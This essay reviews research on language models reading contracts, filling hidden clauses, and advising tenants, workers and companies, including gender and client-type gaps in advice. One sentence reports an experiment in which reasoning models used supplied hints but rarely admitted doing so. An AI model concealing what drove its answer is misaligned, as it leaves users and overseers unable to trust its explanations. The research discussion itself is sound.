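Some small models did far better on these questions than GPT-3 had. In *LegalBench*, Flan scored 93.2 out of 100 with about 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Unlike GPT-3, Flan was further trained on a wide range of tasks with instructions, which probably helped. Three other models of similar size to Flan scored 46.1, 31.7 and 0.8. The model that scored 0.8 almost certainly rarely gave a usable answer, since random guessing on yes/no questions would score much higher. A low score on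 this test is therefore not always evidence of misreading.

*ArabLegalEval* (2024), a set of legal tests in Arabic, includes an Arabic version of the same task. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored between 86% and 90% depending on how it was prompted, while GPT-3.5 scored 77% with one of those prompting methods. The smaller Llama 3 8B ranged from 35% to 75%, so prompting can change a weak model's score by more than any difference Kolt found between the two sides.

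These are overall scores, so a model could score well and still do much worse on pro-consumer terms. Flan's score of 93.2 means roughly 27 mistakes in 400 questions. If the set keeps the original proportions, about 90 of the questions concern pro-consumer terms. If all 27 mistakes were on those questions, accuracy would be only 70% on them and 100% on the rest. If the mistakes instead followed the same pattern as GPT-3's, accuracy would be about 88% on pro-consumer questions and 95% on pro-company ones.

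Another task in *LegalBench* shows that this can happen. GPT-4 had to decide whether evidence was hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. It got about 83% of the 94 cases right overall, but only 45% of those where someone offered the statement for another purpose. *LegalBench* revealed this gap by sorting the cases by type. Nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown by side for a later model on the consumer contract questions, though this would only require labeling the existing questions.

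All of these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and might make too few mistakes on excerpts this short for a meaningful comparison between the sides. A harder test would use whole contracts, where the model must find a protection that may be many pages away from the clause it limits. In *LegalBench*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each averaged at least 88% when identifying short contract clauses, but only 74% to 75% when classifying company disclosures one or two pages long. The tasks also differed, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores. A new test could also include questions the contract doesn't answer, which Kolt left out, to see whether a model invents more rights for the company than for the customer.

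## Do models expect the usual term even when the contract says otherwise?

GPT-3 may have done worse on pro-consumer terms because it expected whatever contracts usually provide. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured this kind of expectation in much newer models. They hid a clause in a real contract, showed people and models the rest, and asked what the missing clause provided. The models were usually right, but they did much worse when the clause was unusual, and they tended to miss the same clauses.

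Kolt asked GPT-3 about terms that were in the text it was given. Here the clause is missing, so a wrong answer shows what the model expected, not that it misread the clause. The same model might interpret the clause correctly if it were included.

### Hiding a clause

Courts often have to settle disputes that a contract doesn't address. Judges usually say they are supplying the term the parties would have agreed on, but nobody can check this because the parties never wrote one. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem by removing a term that the parties did write. They borrowed the idea from machine learning, where developers train some models by hiding words in a sentence and scoring the models' guesses.

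They took three contracts from American court records. The records are behind a paywall, so the contracts are less likely to be in training data. For each contract, they invented a dispute that the hidden clause would settle and wrote four possible answers, shown in random order. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice.

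The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. Each ran 20 times without web access. Newer models have since replaced them, but Arbel and Hoffman chose not to update the panel, partly because a newer model might have been trained on discussion of the study.

### The injured worker's settlement

One of the contracts was between a law firm and a worker injured on the job. The firm would take 33.3% of whatever he recovered if the case ended before it filed a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and 40% after that. In the invented dispute, the firm tells him that similar cases have produced judgments of around $210,000 but that his could take two or three years. A day after he signs, the employer's lawyer makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $60,000. He has been out of work for three months, so he accepts without consulting the firm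 and then tells it he no longer needs its services. The question is whether he owes the firm a fee.

Readers could choose from four answers to whether the client owed the firm its fee. The two "no" answers were that he owed nothing because the firm had no part in the settlement, or because a client can cancel within a reasonable time. The two "yes" answers were that he owed the fee as the agreement calculates it, or that he owed it only if the firm had obtained a written settlement offer.

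The rest of the agreement contains some clues. It defines the client's recovery broadly and gives the firm a lien, a claim on any money he receives, to secure its fee. But it also gives the firm special protection if the client dismisses it after a written offer arrives, which makes the last answer seem plausible. The hidden clause requires both sides to consent to any settlement and makes a client who settles alone owe "the full contingency fee plus any costs advanced". In answer to a follow-up question about the amount, the worker owes about $20,000 of his $60,000 after one day as a client, because the lower percentage applies until the firm files a complaint.

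About 71% of the public got the first question right, and the leading models always did. But the models may not have used the clues, because they did just as well when Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and supplied only its title and the dispute. They already expected a law firm's agreement to protect its fee this way. The question was also only about what the clause provided, not whether a court would enforce it against the client. Those were separate issues for the void repair clauses in Massachusetts leases too.

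### People and models compared

The second contract is between a talent agency and a touring rapper, who cancels a show after a fall. In the third, a drinks company has agreed to buy all its bottles from one manufacturer. It tells the manufacturer it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them.

| Contract | What the hidden clause provided | Whom it favoured | Public's accuracy | Models without the contract |
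|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Full commission despite the cancellation, unless the agency was grossly negligent | Agency | 32.2% | Barely above chance |
| Contingency fee | Full fee if the client settles alone | Law firm | 71.1% | As accurate as with it |
| Bottles | Buyer pays for stock made on the strength of its forecast | Manufacturer | 61.6% | As accurate as with it |

Averaged over the three, the models were right 88.3% of the time, the lawyers about 59% and the public 55%. Law students did slightly better than the public, but the differences between the groups of people were not statistically significant. Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GLM 5.1 scored 70%. Some of the gap between people and models may be due to differences in effort. The contracts were long, the public earned about $12 an hour, and the lawyers were volunteers whom Arbel and Hoffman found mostly through alumni networks.

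Careful readers of the artist contract could find a strong hint in another section, which states that "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". Two-thirds of the public still missed the answer.

On the bottle contract, the lawyers scored 37.5%, well below the public. Most of those who got it wrong answered that the buyer owed nothing without a signed purchase order. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs*, his own summary of the research, that their comments showed they had thought about this and believed it was the industry default. Their knowledge of typical supply contracts misled them about this one. So language models aren't alone in expecting the usual term.

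The marking of this question is debatable. One answer marked wrong was that the buyer had to pay because the manufacturer had held the bottles for so long, and the hidden clause does mention stock held for more than three months. Arbel and Hoffman admit this answer is tempting but argue that the forecast is what matters.

The models had more trouble with the follow-up question about price. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price, $8,950 in the example, or the cost of raw materials and storage. Of the 120 model runs, 84 got the first bottle question right, but none of those got the price question right. In 81 of those 84, the model chose the price listed at the start of the contract, $8,516. Across all three contracts, models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with roughly 26% for people and 6.25% for guessing.

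### Were the models reading the contract?

Without the contracts, the models' overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 68%. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the text of the particular contract. The scores fit this estimate, since the models beat chance by 63 points with the contracts and by 43 points, about two-thirds as much, without them.

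This split depends heavily on the choice of contracts. Reading the contract made no measurable difference for two of the three, so the whole drop came from the artist contract. The results would have suggested that models follow the text closely if all three had been artist contracts, or that reading it has no effect if all three had been contingency-fee agreements.

In a second check, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help rewrite each contract in favour of the other side, but kept the questions and possible answers the same. Accuracy was 60%, but their two accounts of the result differ on what counted as accurate. Hoffman's summary describes the models switching to an incorrect answer, which implies that he and Arbel scored them against the original clause. If so, the models still gave the old answer 60% of the time with the rewritten contract, only eight points below the 68% they gave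 with no contract at all.

The paper instead treats 60% as the accuracy to expect on "deals written against the grain", which implies that the rewritten contracts have their own right answers. On this reading, the models followed the rewritten contract in 60% of cases and failed to in the other 40%. But no real parties wrote these contracts, so the researchers would have had to judge the right answers themselves. The paper calls the models "excessively obstinate" on this test, which seems fair on either reading.

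Arbel and Hoffman also wanted to check that the models weren't just good at multiple-choice tests. They collected 145 agreements that American companies had recently filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, hid a clause in each, and asked a yes/no question about who should win a dispute. On the first 60, the models were right 76% of the time when given only a description of the dispute and 82% of the time with the contract.

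The contract made more difference to the hard disputes. For each model, the researchers counted a dispute as hard if the other two models in the test mostly got it wrong without the contract. Supplying the contract raised accuracy on these disputes from 26% to 49%, which is good evidence that the models used the text. But random guessing would score 50% on a yes/no question, so the contract only brought the models from well below chance to about chance. The analysis was also exploratory, and when the researchers tried to pick out hard disputes in advance, they found no reliable gain from supplying the contract.

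### Unusual clauses in 119 recent contracts

Three contracts are too few to show how common this problem is, so Arbel and Hoffman ran the multiple-choice test on 119 more from the same public filings. All but one dated from 2025 or 2026. Each of the six models answered once per contract, and 87% of the 714 predictions were right. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 92% across the models.

Memory of the contracts can't explain this result for at least two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Both finished training in August 2025, and both did as well on the 112 contracts that companies filed after that as on the full set.

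The models did best on documents that drafters largely copy from templates. They were right about 98% of the time on promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt), 96% on agreements to buy securities and 95% on credit facilities. They scored lower on what Arbel and Hoffman describe as the more negotiated or bespoke terms: 76% on employment agreements, 67% on registration rights (which let investors have their shares registered for public sale) and 61% on indemnification. The employment contracts that companies have to file belong mostly to senior executives, so the 76% is weak evidence of how models would do on the forms that ordinary workers sign.

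The most important comparison is between usual and unusual clauses. Arbel and Hoffman had a model classify each hidden clause by whether it matched or departed from the market or legal default. Accuracy was 93.6% on clauses that matched and 59.8% on clauses that reversed it. The paper gives only these percentages, but together with the overall score they imply the following counts:

| Hidden clause | Contracts | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Accuracy |
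|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the default | 97 | 545 | 37 | 93.6% |
| Reversed the default | 22 | 79 | 53 | 59.8% |

The models therefore made well over half of their mistakes on fewer than a fifth of the clauses. But a model that only recited the usual term would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses, so these models were also using the rest of the contract.

The 59.8% is a rough estimate. Replacing one clause that every model got right with one that every model missed would have lowered it by 4.5 points. The classification may also exaggerate the gap. A model labeled the unusual clauses, and if its predictions resembled those of the tested models, it would have tended to label as unusual the clauses they predicted wrongly. Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive and note that experts might disagree about the labels. In a fairer test, lawyers would label the clauses before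 any model tried to predict them.

Arbel and Hoffman also point out that about 60% is still higher than any group of people scored. However, the people only answered questions about the three original contracts. Nobody tested lawyers on the 22 unusual clauses, and the lawyers' score on the bottles suggests they might have done badly.

All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and the classifying model labelled all five as reversing a default. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. All six models chose the same wrong answer on two of the five.

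The models' mistakes overlapped across the rest of the sample as well. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.75, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both models fail on exactly the same contracts. If six models each made mistakes 12.6% of the time, independently of one another, all six would miss a given contract about four times in a million. In this sample, all six missed five of the 119 contracts. Checking one model's answer with another therefore provides much less of a second opinion than it appears to, particularly about unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman reach the same conclusion about using a panel of models in court.

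### A pull towards convention or towards the drafter?

These results are good evidence that models lean towards convention, perhaps because common wording appears so often in training text, but they don't show that models favour the party that wrote the contract. A model that defaults to the usual term or the legal rule will favour whichever party benefits from it, which is sometimes the weaker one. The Massachusetts rule on repairs, for example, protects tenants.

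Some mistakes in the experiments went against the party that the hidden clause favoured. The lawyers who expected a signed purchase order gave the drinks company a defence it had signed away. The models that chose the listed price on the follow-up question denied the manufacturer the higher current price. In the licence that all six models missed, the unusual clause helped the licensee, so expecting the owner to have a veto would have favoured the owner.

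Arbel and Hoffman also counted a clause as conventional if it matched "the applicable market or legal default". The two may be much the same for many commercial contracts, but they often conflict in consumer contracts. Every company in Boyack's survey reserved the right to change its terms without the customer's agreement, a right it would not have without such a clause. A tendency to expect the market term would therefore favor the company, while a tendency to expect the legal default would favor the customer. Because the classification combined the two, the results can't show which one the models tend to expect.

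We can't answer the question from the three original contracts either, because all three hidden clauses favoured the side waiting to be paid. The agency and the law firm are probably also repeat players, while the injured worker may sign only one fee agreement in his life. The bottle contract is between two companies. Arbel and Hoffman do not analyse their results this way, and three clauses are very little evidence. But if the models did favour repeat players, that bias would have raised their scores by pushing them towards the right answers in at least two of the three cases.

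One small piece of evidence against such a bias is that the models did barely better than chance without the artist contract. If they simply expected agencies to win, they should have chosen the full commission much more often, although some might have picked the answer that gave the agency only part of it.

The 119 contracts could provide a better test. A researcher could divide the 22 unusual clauses into those that changed the default in the drafter's favour and those that changed it against the drafter. If models only expect convention, they should do about equally badly on both groups. If they also favour drafters, they should do worse on the clauses that went against the drafter. But with about 11 clauses in each group, the test would detect only a very large difference, and a contract negotiated by two sets of lawyers may have no single drafter. Standard forms would work better because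 it is clear who wrote them.

### Should courts ask models what a contract means?

Arbel and Hoffman designed their experiment partly to answer critics of their earlier paper, *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which argued that language models could help courts work out what contracts mean. The same year, a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance dispute covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

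Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that such answers are too unstable to rely on. One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement from the 2024 article. The couple had agreed to measure the length of their marriage up to the date one of them filed for divorce, but the wife filed, withdrew and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues gave the same text to a later OpenAI model, and it favored the first by more than 2 to 1.

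The researchers then made the question multiple-choice. GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91% of the time, regardless of which filing it was, and one version of Claude 3 did much the same. These models are obsolete, and GPT-4 seemed less sensitive to the order of the options. But GPT-4 was more likely to choose the second filing when the researchers swapped the husband's and wife's names.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, also found that very small changes in a prompt could reverse a chatbot's answer. They argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means, but could use them to find overlooked arguments. Jonathan Choi similarly concluded that models' answers are unstable, in an article that calls off-the-shelf models unreliable judges.

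Arbel and Hoffman reply that critics should compare models with people, who are inconsistent too. Using Choi's published figures, they calculate that GPT-4.1 reversed its verdict in at most 3% of 2,000 rewordings for two of his five cases, 2% to 9% for a third, and between 28% and 52% for the other two. All five cases came from hard appeals. They also calculate that, on questions about the ordinary meaning of words, a typical person's answers were about as far from the human average as the models' answers were.

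This is a reasonable defence of models in easy cases, but a court is most likely to want help with hard ones. They also found some instability in their own experiments. In the yes/no test, they asked each question twice, once about whether the first party should win and once about whether the second should. The two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

Grimmelmann and colleagues' deeper objection is that a perfectly stable method could still measure the wrong thing. A huge survey asking breakfast cereal buyers how hot the sun is would give a precise answer, but it would only show what those people believe. The researchers think legal interpretation has the same problem, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

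Hiding a clause answers this objection well because the parties' own words provide the ground truth, but it only works for terms they agreed on and wrote down. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their results reveal little about points the parties disagreed on, or about cases where a court should openly decide what is fair. A written term may also leave traces elsewhere in the document, as the agency's commission did, while a problem nobody thought of may leave none. Hoffman also notes that recognising the right answer among four is easier than drafting the missing term.

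Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reliability than Arbel and Hoffman suggest. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 also agreed when both were choosing option A, and in the 119 contracts the models often made the same mistake. Asking a model to explain itself may not help much. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which reasoning models used hints they were given but, in most settings, mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A model could similarly cite a clause when it was really relying on what such contracts usually say.

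The two sides disagree less about tasks whose answers can be checked. For example, Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest that courts could use a model to find common but invalid clauses in rental agreements, after testing it on agreements where the right answers are known. That would be useful to tenants, and the model wouldn't have to infer what anyone intended.

### Contracts that one side never read

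Arbel and Hoffman mainly recommend their method for commercial contracts. They are more cautious about using it for people who rarely make such deals, such as a painting contractor taking on a first large construction job. A model might miss the social context and get the answer wrong, so they would want these people to agree to the method first.

For consumer contracts, they concede that the method may produce answers "that benefit firms". They argue that the main alternative, a survey of what consumers reasonably expect, may not favour consumers any more. Consumers learn what to expect from the contracts they have already signed, so they are unlikely to describe a term that protects them. Surveys also cost more than asking a model. But a court could instead apply the legal default when the company's form doesn't address the issue, since the company wrote the form and could have included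 the term it wanted.

They also propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name the model that will help interpret their contract. Two companies with lawyers could run a draft through the model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and change anything they disliked. In a standard-form contract, the company would write this clause too, so it could try several models on its form and name the one whose answers suited it best, and hardly any customers would check.

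## Do models give individuals weaker advice than companies?

A model can read a clause correctly and still give one client less help with it than another. Snell's 2025 student article *Artificial Incompetence?* tested for this with a commercial lease. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, recommended renegotiation a little less strongly to individuals than to companies or nonprofits. Other researchers have found clear differences in salary advice, some in much newer models, but those studies mostly compare different kinds of workers.

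### One lease, four tenants

Snell told the model that it was helping a client rent commercial space for their business. She described the client only as an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit organisation. She then showed the model, one at a time, 30 fairly neutral lease provisions that she had drafted with help from Claude. For each provision, the model had to reply with a single number from 0 (the client should accept the wording) to 100 (the client should renegotiate it).

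A model can give a different number each time, so Snell used the probabilities of its five most likely answers. These were the figures for the individual client and the "Premises" clause, which just identifies the space:

| Answer | Probability | Answer × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7863 | 19.657 |
| 50 | 0.1118 | 5.591 |
| 75 | 0.0697 | 5.225 |
| 20 | 0.0063 | 0.125 |
| 85 | 0.0058 | 0.497 |
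| Total | 0.9799 | 31.095 |

The five answers account for about 98% of the probability, so the weighted average is 31.095 / 0.9799 = 31.73. Snell calculated this score for every client and clause, then subtracted the individual's score from each other client's score. The last column below leaves out the clause with the largest positive gap.

| Client | Average difference from individual | Largest positive gap | Largest negative gap | Average without largest positive gap |
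|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corporation | +3.98 | +39.28 | −5.82 | +2.76 |
| Large corporation | +2.99 | +22.68 | −8.42 | +2.31 |
| Nonprofit | +3.71 | +29.43 | −5.36 | +2.82 |

The differences were close to zero for most clauses. A few were much larger, and nearly all of those were toward telling the organisation to renegotiate. One clause accounts for about a third of the small corporation's average gap.

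Snell concludes that ChatGPT may discriminate against individuals. All three comparisons show a gap in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because each subtracts the same set of scores for the individual. If a few of those scores happened to be low, all three gaps would grow.

She did not test for statistical significance, explaining that the model's output changes from one run to the next. That is a reason to repeat the experiment and measure the variation. She could also have tested whether the 30 differences for each client were consistently above zero. Without these checks, nobody can tell how much of a three- or four-point gap is noise. She also used only one model, one type of contract and one prompt, and acknowledges that different wording could have changed the results.

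### Is a higher score better advice?

Even if the gap is real, most clients might never notice it. If the model always answered either 25 or 50, a four-point gap in the average would mean that it answered 50 to one client 16 percentage points more often than to the other, so both would get the same number most of the time.

Real clients also want to know what is wrong with a clause, what to ask for instead and what to do if the landlord refuses. Snell asked for numbers so that she wouldn't have to judge the quality of written advice herself. This made the comparison objective but left out most of what a tenant would use. Two clients could both get a 50 but receive very different explanations.

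A higher score isn't always better advice. A clause that only identifies the space leaves little to renegotiate, so a score of 10 for it would be better advice than a 60. A tenant who contests every clause may also lose the premises to someone less demanding.

Snell suggests that the model may assume individuals have less bargaining power. That could be realistic, and advice based on it could save a small tenant from a pointless fight. Such advice could also discourage tenants from making requests that the landlord would have accepted. But bargaining power doesn't explain the results very well. The large corporation should have the most, yet its average score was the closest to the individual's. The nonprofit's results clustered around zero, and Snell took this as a sign that the model treats nonprofits most like individuals, but the nonprofit's average gap was larger than the large corporation's.

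The results don't show that the model favours repeat players, either. A small company or a nonprofit may rent an office once in ten years, which makes it a one-shot party like the individual. The large corporation is the client most likely to be a repeat player, but it got lower scores on average than the small company. More importantly, all four clients were tenants. Snell never asked the model to advise the landlord, who usually supplies the lease, so her experiment can't show whether tenants get weaker advice than landlords.

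### Paying for a better term

Customers who ask for better terms can also reveal how much they are willing to pay. Engel's *The Negotiation Trap* (2024) used GPT-4o to estimate how much a supplier could gain from this. The model forecast the prices and sales of a company that makes custom video screens for €20,000 each and has no serious competitors. The model did not advise anyone or act as a customer.

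In the baseline, every customer gets the same contract and the company bears the risk of delays and shortages. In the other versions, customers choose among three contracts. "Gold" guarantees the specifications and the delivery date, "silver" lets the company move the date, and "bronze" lets it cancel. For each version, Engel asked for the price 100 times and for the number of sales 100 times, then combined the answers to calculate profits.

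| How the company offers the choice | Estimated profit compared with one contract for everyone |
|---|---|
| Gold is the default, cheaper contracts are "savings" | +16% |
| All three prices announced in advance | +29% |
| Bronze is the default, better contracts are "upgrades" | +32% |
| Company sets the price after the customer chooses | +39% |

Engel attributes the extra profit to price discrimination, which means charging each customer according to what they will pay. Someone who insists on a delivery date reveals that the date matters to them, and perhaps that they would pay more for the screen too. A customer whose chatbot recommends insisting on the guarantee may therefore get it at a price well above its cost to the company. But customers who don't care about the date can get a cheaper contract, so a menu doesn't hurt everyone.

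These figures are GPT-4o's guesses about an imaginary market. Engel asked about prices and sales separately and matched the answers afterwards, so a high price could be paired with an unrealistic number of sales. He accepts that some pairs may be implausible but argues that this affects every version equally. Competition would also make it harder for a company to charge more for the guarantee. The experiment gives reason not to assume that every renegotiated term benefits the customer, but it is weak evidence of how much companies would gain.

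### The same job from both sides

Unlike Snell's experiment, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sides of a deal, in this case a salary negotiation. It tested four versions of ChatGPT with prompts that described a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager and asked what the opening offer should be. Half of the prompts were written as if by the graduate and half as if by the hiring manager. Each version answered 98,800 prompts, which also varied the graduate's university, degree subject and pronouns.

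| ChatGPT version | Graduate's opening figure minus employer's, average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $4,321 | $7,500 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $13,369 | $20,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | $22,907 | $25,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $22,357 | $23,000 |

All four versions told the graduate to open higher than the employer, as a competent adviser to each side would. This is some evidence that the models didn't simply give everyone the employer's figure, but it doesn't show whether the advice was equally good for both. If the job was worth $120,000, openings of $130,000 for the graduate and $110,000 for the employer would be balanced. Openings of $120,000 and $100,000 would have the same gap but favour the employer. Geiger and colleagues had no reliable figure for what this graduate should earn, so they couldn't tell whether the advice was balanced.

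The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of side. GPT-4o recommended around $20,000 more than GPT-4 Turbo to both graduates and employers. It recommended over $30,000 more than either version of GPT-3.5 to graduates, and roughly $16,000 to $21,000 more to employers. On average, a graduate who followed the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 would have asked for about $8,000 less than an employer who followed GPT-4o would have offered. At the time, people got GPT-3.5 if they used ChatGPT without an account or had used up their GPT-4o allowance. An individual could therefore get worse advice than a company just by using a cheaper model, even if neither model favoured employers.

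These versions are obsolete, and the test covered only one job at one company. The same method would be easy to apply to a lease or consumer terms, but no one seems to have published a test that compares a current model's answers to a tenant and a landlord about the same clause.

### Advice that changes with the worker

There is better recent evidence that models change their advice depending on who the client is, even when the deal is the same. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for salary targets for job candidates with identical qualifications. Only the candidates' first names and pronouns indicated their gender. Across 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher targets for men on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5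 Flash fell in between.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Ten ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, while wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The odds of a model giving remote work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was similar. For men, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for company shares and 1.4 times as high for severance pay.

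Some of this advice might suit the people who receive it. Born and colleagues point out that women may on average value flexible work more, but the prompts included nothing about what these candidates wanted. A woman who follows the advice could leave shares or severance pay out of the negotiation without knowing that the model would have told a man to ask for them. The researchers did not test whether people follow such advice, or whether the differences come from pretraining or a later stage of training.

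Geiger and colleagues had found much smaller gender gaps. GPT-4 Turbo recommended an average of $1,324 more for "he" than for "she" when the graduate asked, but there was no significant difference when the employer asked. The two teams used different jobs and signalled gender in different ways, so their results don't show that newer models are more biased.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a specialist in Denver should request, describing the applicant by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Of 400 comparisons between applicants, 111 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested less for women than for men, and usually less for refugees than for expatriates.

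The same researchers also told models to answer exam questions as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant type. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the exam experiment gave the identity to the model and the salary experiment gave it to the user. Still, a developer who checked only the exam scores would have missed the large differences in the models' salary advice.

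None of this shows that models generally take the employer's view of work. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed with claims about the workplace and with reversed versions of those claims. All ten favoured remote work over office work and a four-day week over a five-day one, and many employers would disagree. But these opinions are only weak evidence about advice, because a model can approve of the four-day week in general and still advise a particular worker not to ask for it.

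### What clients ask and what they leave out

Snell, Geiger and colleagues, and Born and colleagues each wrote their own prompts and kept them almost identical for every client. This isolates the effect of the client's identity, but it excludes another likely cause of unequal advice, differences in how people ask for help.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, measured both effects for savings and investments. They had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, then gave these to GPT-5.2. It advised men to put more of their money into diversified share funds than it advised women to. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. The labels accounted for about a third of the gap. The rest came from differences in what men and women had written, and remained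 when both had the same label. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

People who had never used AI for financial guidance wrote prompts that led the model to recommend saving less. In a simulation of following the advice for life, their prompts led to around 5% less wealth at age 60. People who scored low on a test of financial knowledge had a similar disadvantage, because the model recommended that they hold fewer shares.

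If contracts work the same way, Snell's method would miss much of the difference between the advice companies get and the advice individuals get. A company's lawyer might upload the whole lease, explain what the business needs and ask for replacement wording. A first-time tenant might paste in one clause and ask whether it is normal. Even a model that ignored who was asking would probably give the lawyer more useful advice.

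A good human adviser would make up for some of this by asking questions. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, found that chatbots often don't ask. They based their test on 65 court cases in which people had relied on unlicensed legal help, and ran it on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four attorneys reviewed 40 of the conversations, on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The attorneys identified failure to ask for essential facts as a serious problem, along with incomplete and misleading advice. The study had no company clients for comparison, but a company with its own lawyers is more likely to supply the important facts unprompted and to notice when the answer overlooks them.

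Newer models were more willing to give legal advice and less likely to send people to a lawyer. This could help individuals, since a refusal hurts a tenant who can't afford a lawyer more than it hurts a company that already has one. But more people may also act on bad advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users of getting legal advice from AI. Only a minority described checking it, for example by asking a second model or other Reddit users. Some of the others may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post about their legal problems on Reddit aren't typical. Still, a tenant who doesn't check is unlikely to discover that a landlord would have received better advice about the same clause.

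## Whom does a contract favour when a model drafts it without being told whose side to take?

In the tests of advice, the model knew who its client was, but a request for a contract often names both parties and leaves the model to divide the repairs, risks and remedies between them. Nobody seems to have measured which party the resulting drafts favour. The few drafts that researchers have published often lean towards whoever normally supplies that kind of form, more through omissions than through harsh wording.

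### Thirteen contracts from plain requests

In *Generative Contracts*, Williams had GPT-4 write 13 kinds of contract in June 2023, including an employment agreement, two leases, a software licence and an app's terms of service. He used the unmodified paid version of ChatGPT. His prompts were short, took no legal knowledge to write, and gave basic facts about the deal, such as the parties and, in most cases, the price.

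Most of the contracts were a page or two long and written in fairly simple language. Williams judged that they captured the deal and that a court would almost certainly enforce them, but he also found mistakes and gaps. The commercial lease doesn't mention subletting, a gardening contract requires the gardener to carry workers' compensation insurance, and the consulting agreement changes the consultant's name from Alice Apple to Alice Brown. Williams thought the contracts were worse than a lawyer's but probably better than a handshake, which is what many people would otherwise use.

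Williams's verdict on quality is out of date. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a test of 13 AI tools on 30 drafting tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best tool, produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time, against 70% for the best human lawyer. The test scored reliability, usefulness and how well a tool fits into a lawyer's work, but not balance, and a reliable draft can still favour one side. Williams didn't measure balance either, but he printed every contract in full, so readers can check it themselves.

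### A lease with no promises from the landlord

For the residential lease, Williams asked for a California agreement "for Bob Brown to lease an apartment owned by Alice Apple", for one year at $1,500 a month. GPT-4 wrote nine sections, three of which (premises, term and governing law) apply to both parties. The other six put duties or risks on Bob, and none puts any on Alice alone.

The section on repairs consists of one sentence: "Tenant will keep the Premises in clean, sanitary, and good condition." It doesn't require the landlord to repair anything. Bob pays a $1,500 deposit against damage, but the lease doesn't require Alice to return it. She can end the lease if he breaks it, but the lease gives him no matching remedy. A section headed "Quiet Enjoyment" normally contains the landlord's promise not to interfere with the tenant's possession, but this one requires Bob not to disturb other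 people.

The only openly one-sided term is in the insurance section: "Landlord is not responsible for any damage to Tenant's personal property." Read literally, it frees the landlord from liability even for damage from a roof that the landlord neglected to fix, as in Furth-Matzkin's experiment.

Omissions don't always favour the landlord. California requires landlords to keep homes habitable even if the lease doesn't mention this duty, though leaving it out could still hurt Bob if he assumes the lease lists all his rights. GPT-4's lease reads like a landlord's form with most of the terms removed, including several that landlords like, such as a late fee, a right for Alice to enter the flat and a ban on subletting.

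The draft's omissions resemble those in the Boston leases that Furth-Matzkin examined, so it could be close to the market term. One draft can't show whether the model was following common practice or favouring landlords.

### Terms for an app

Williams also asked for terms of service for a mobile app called "Fun App". The company can change these terms at any time by posting a new version, and it can cut off a user "at our sole discretion, at any time and without notice to you". It disclaims the implied warranties, excludes indirect damages and sends all disputes to California courts.

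In this one case, GPT-4's model default was milder than the market term, at least among large companies. The Fun App terms have no arbitration clause, class-action ban, jury waiver, shortened deadline for claims or cap on damages. They also don't require users to indemnify the company, although the terms of most AI products do. Scored roughly on Boyack's 14-point scale, they would get between 5 and 7, while the companies in her survey averaged 10.4.

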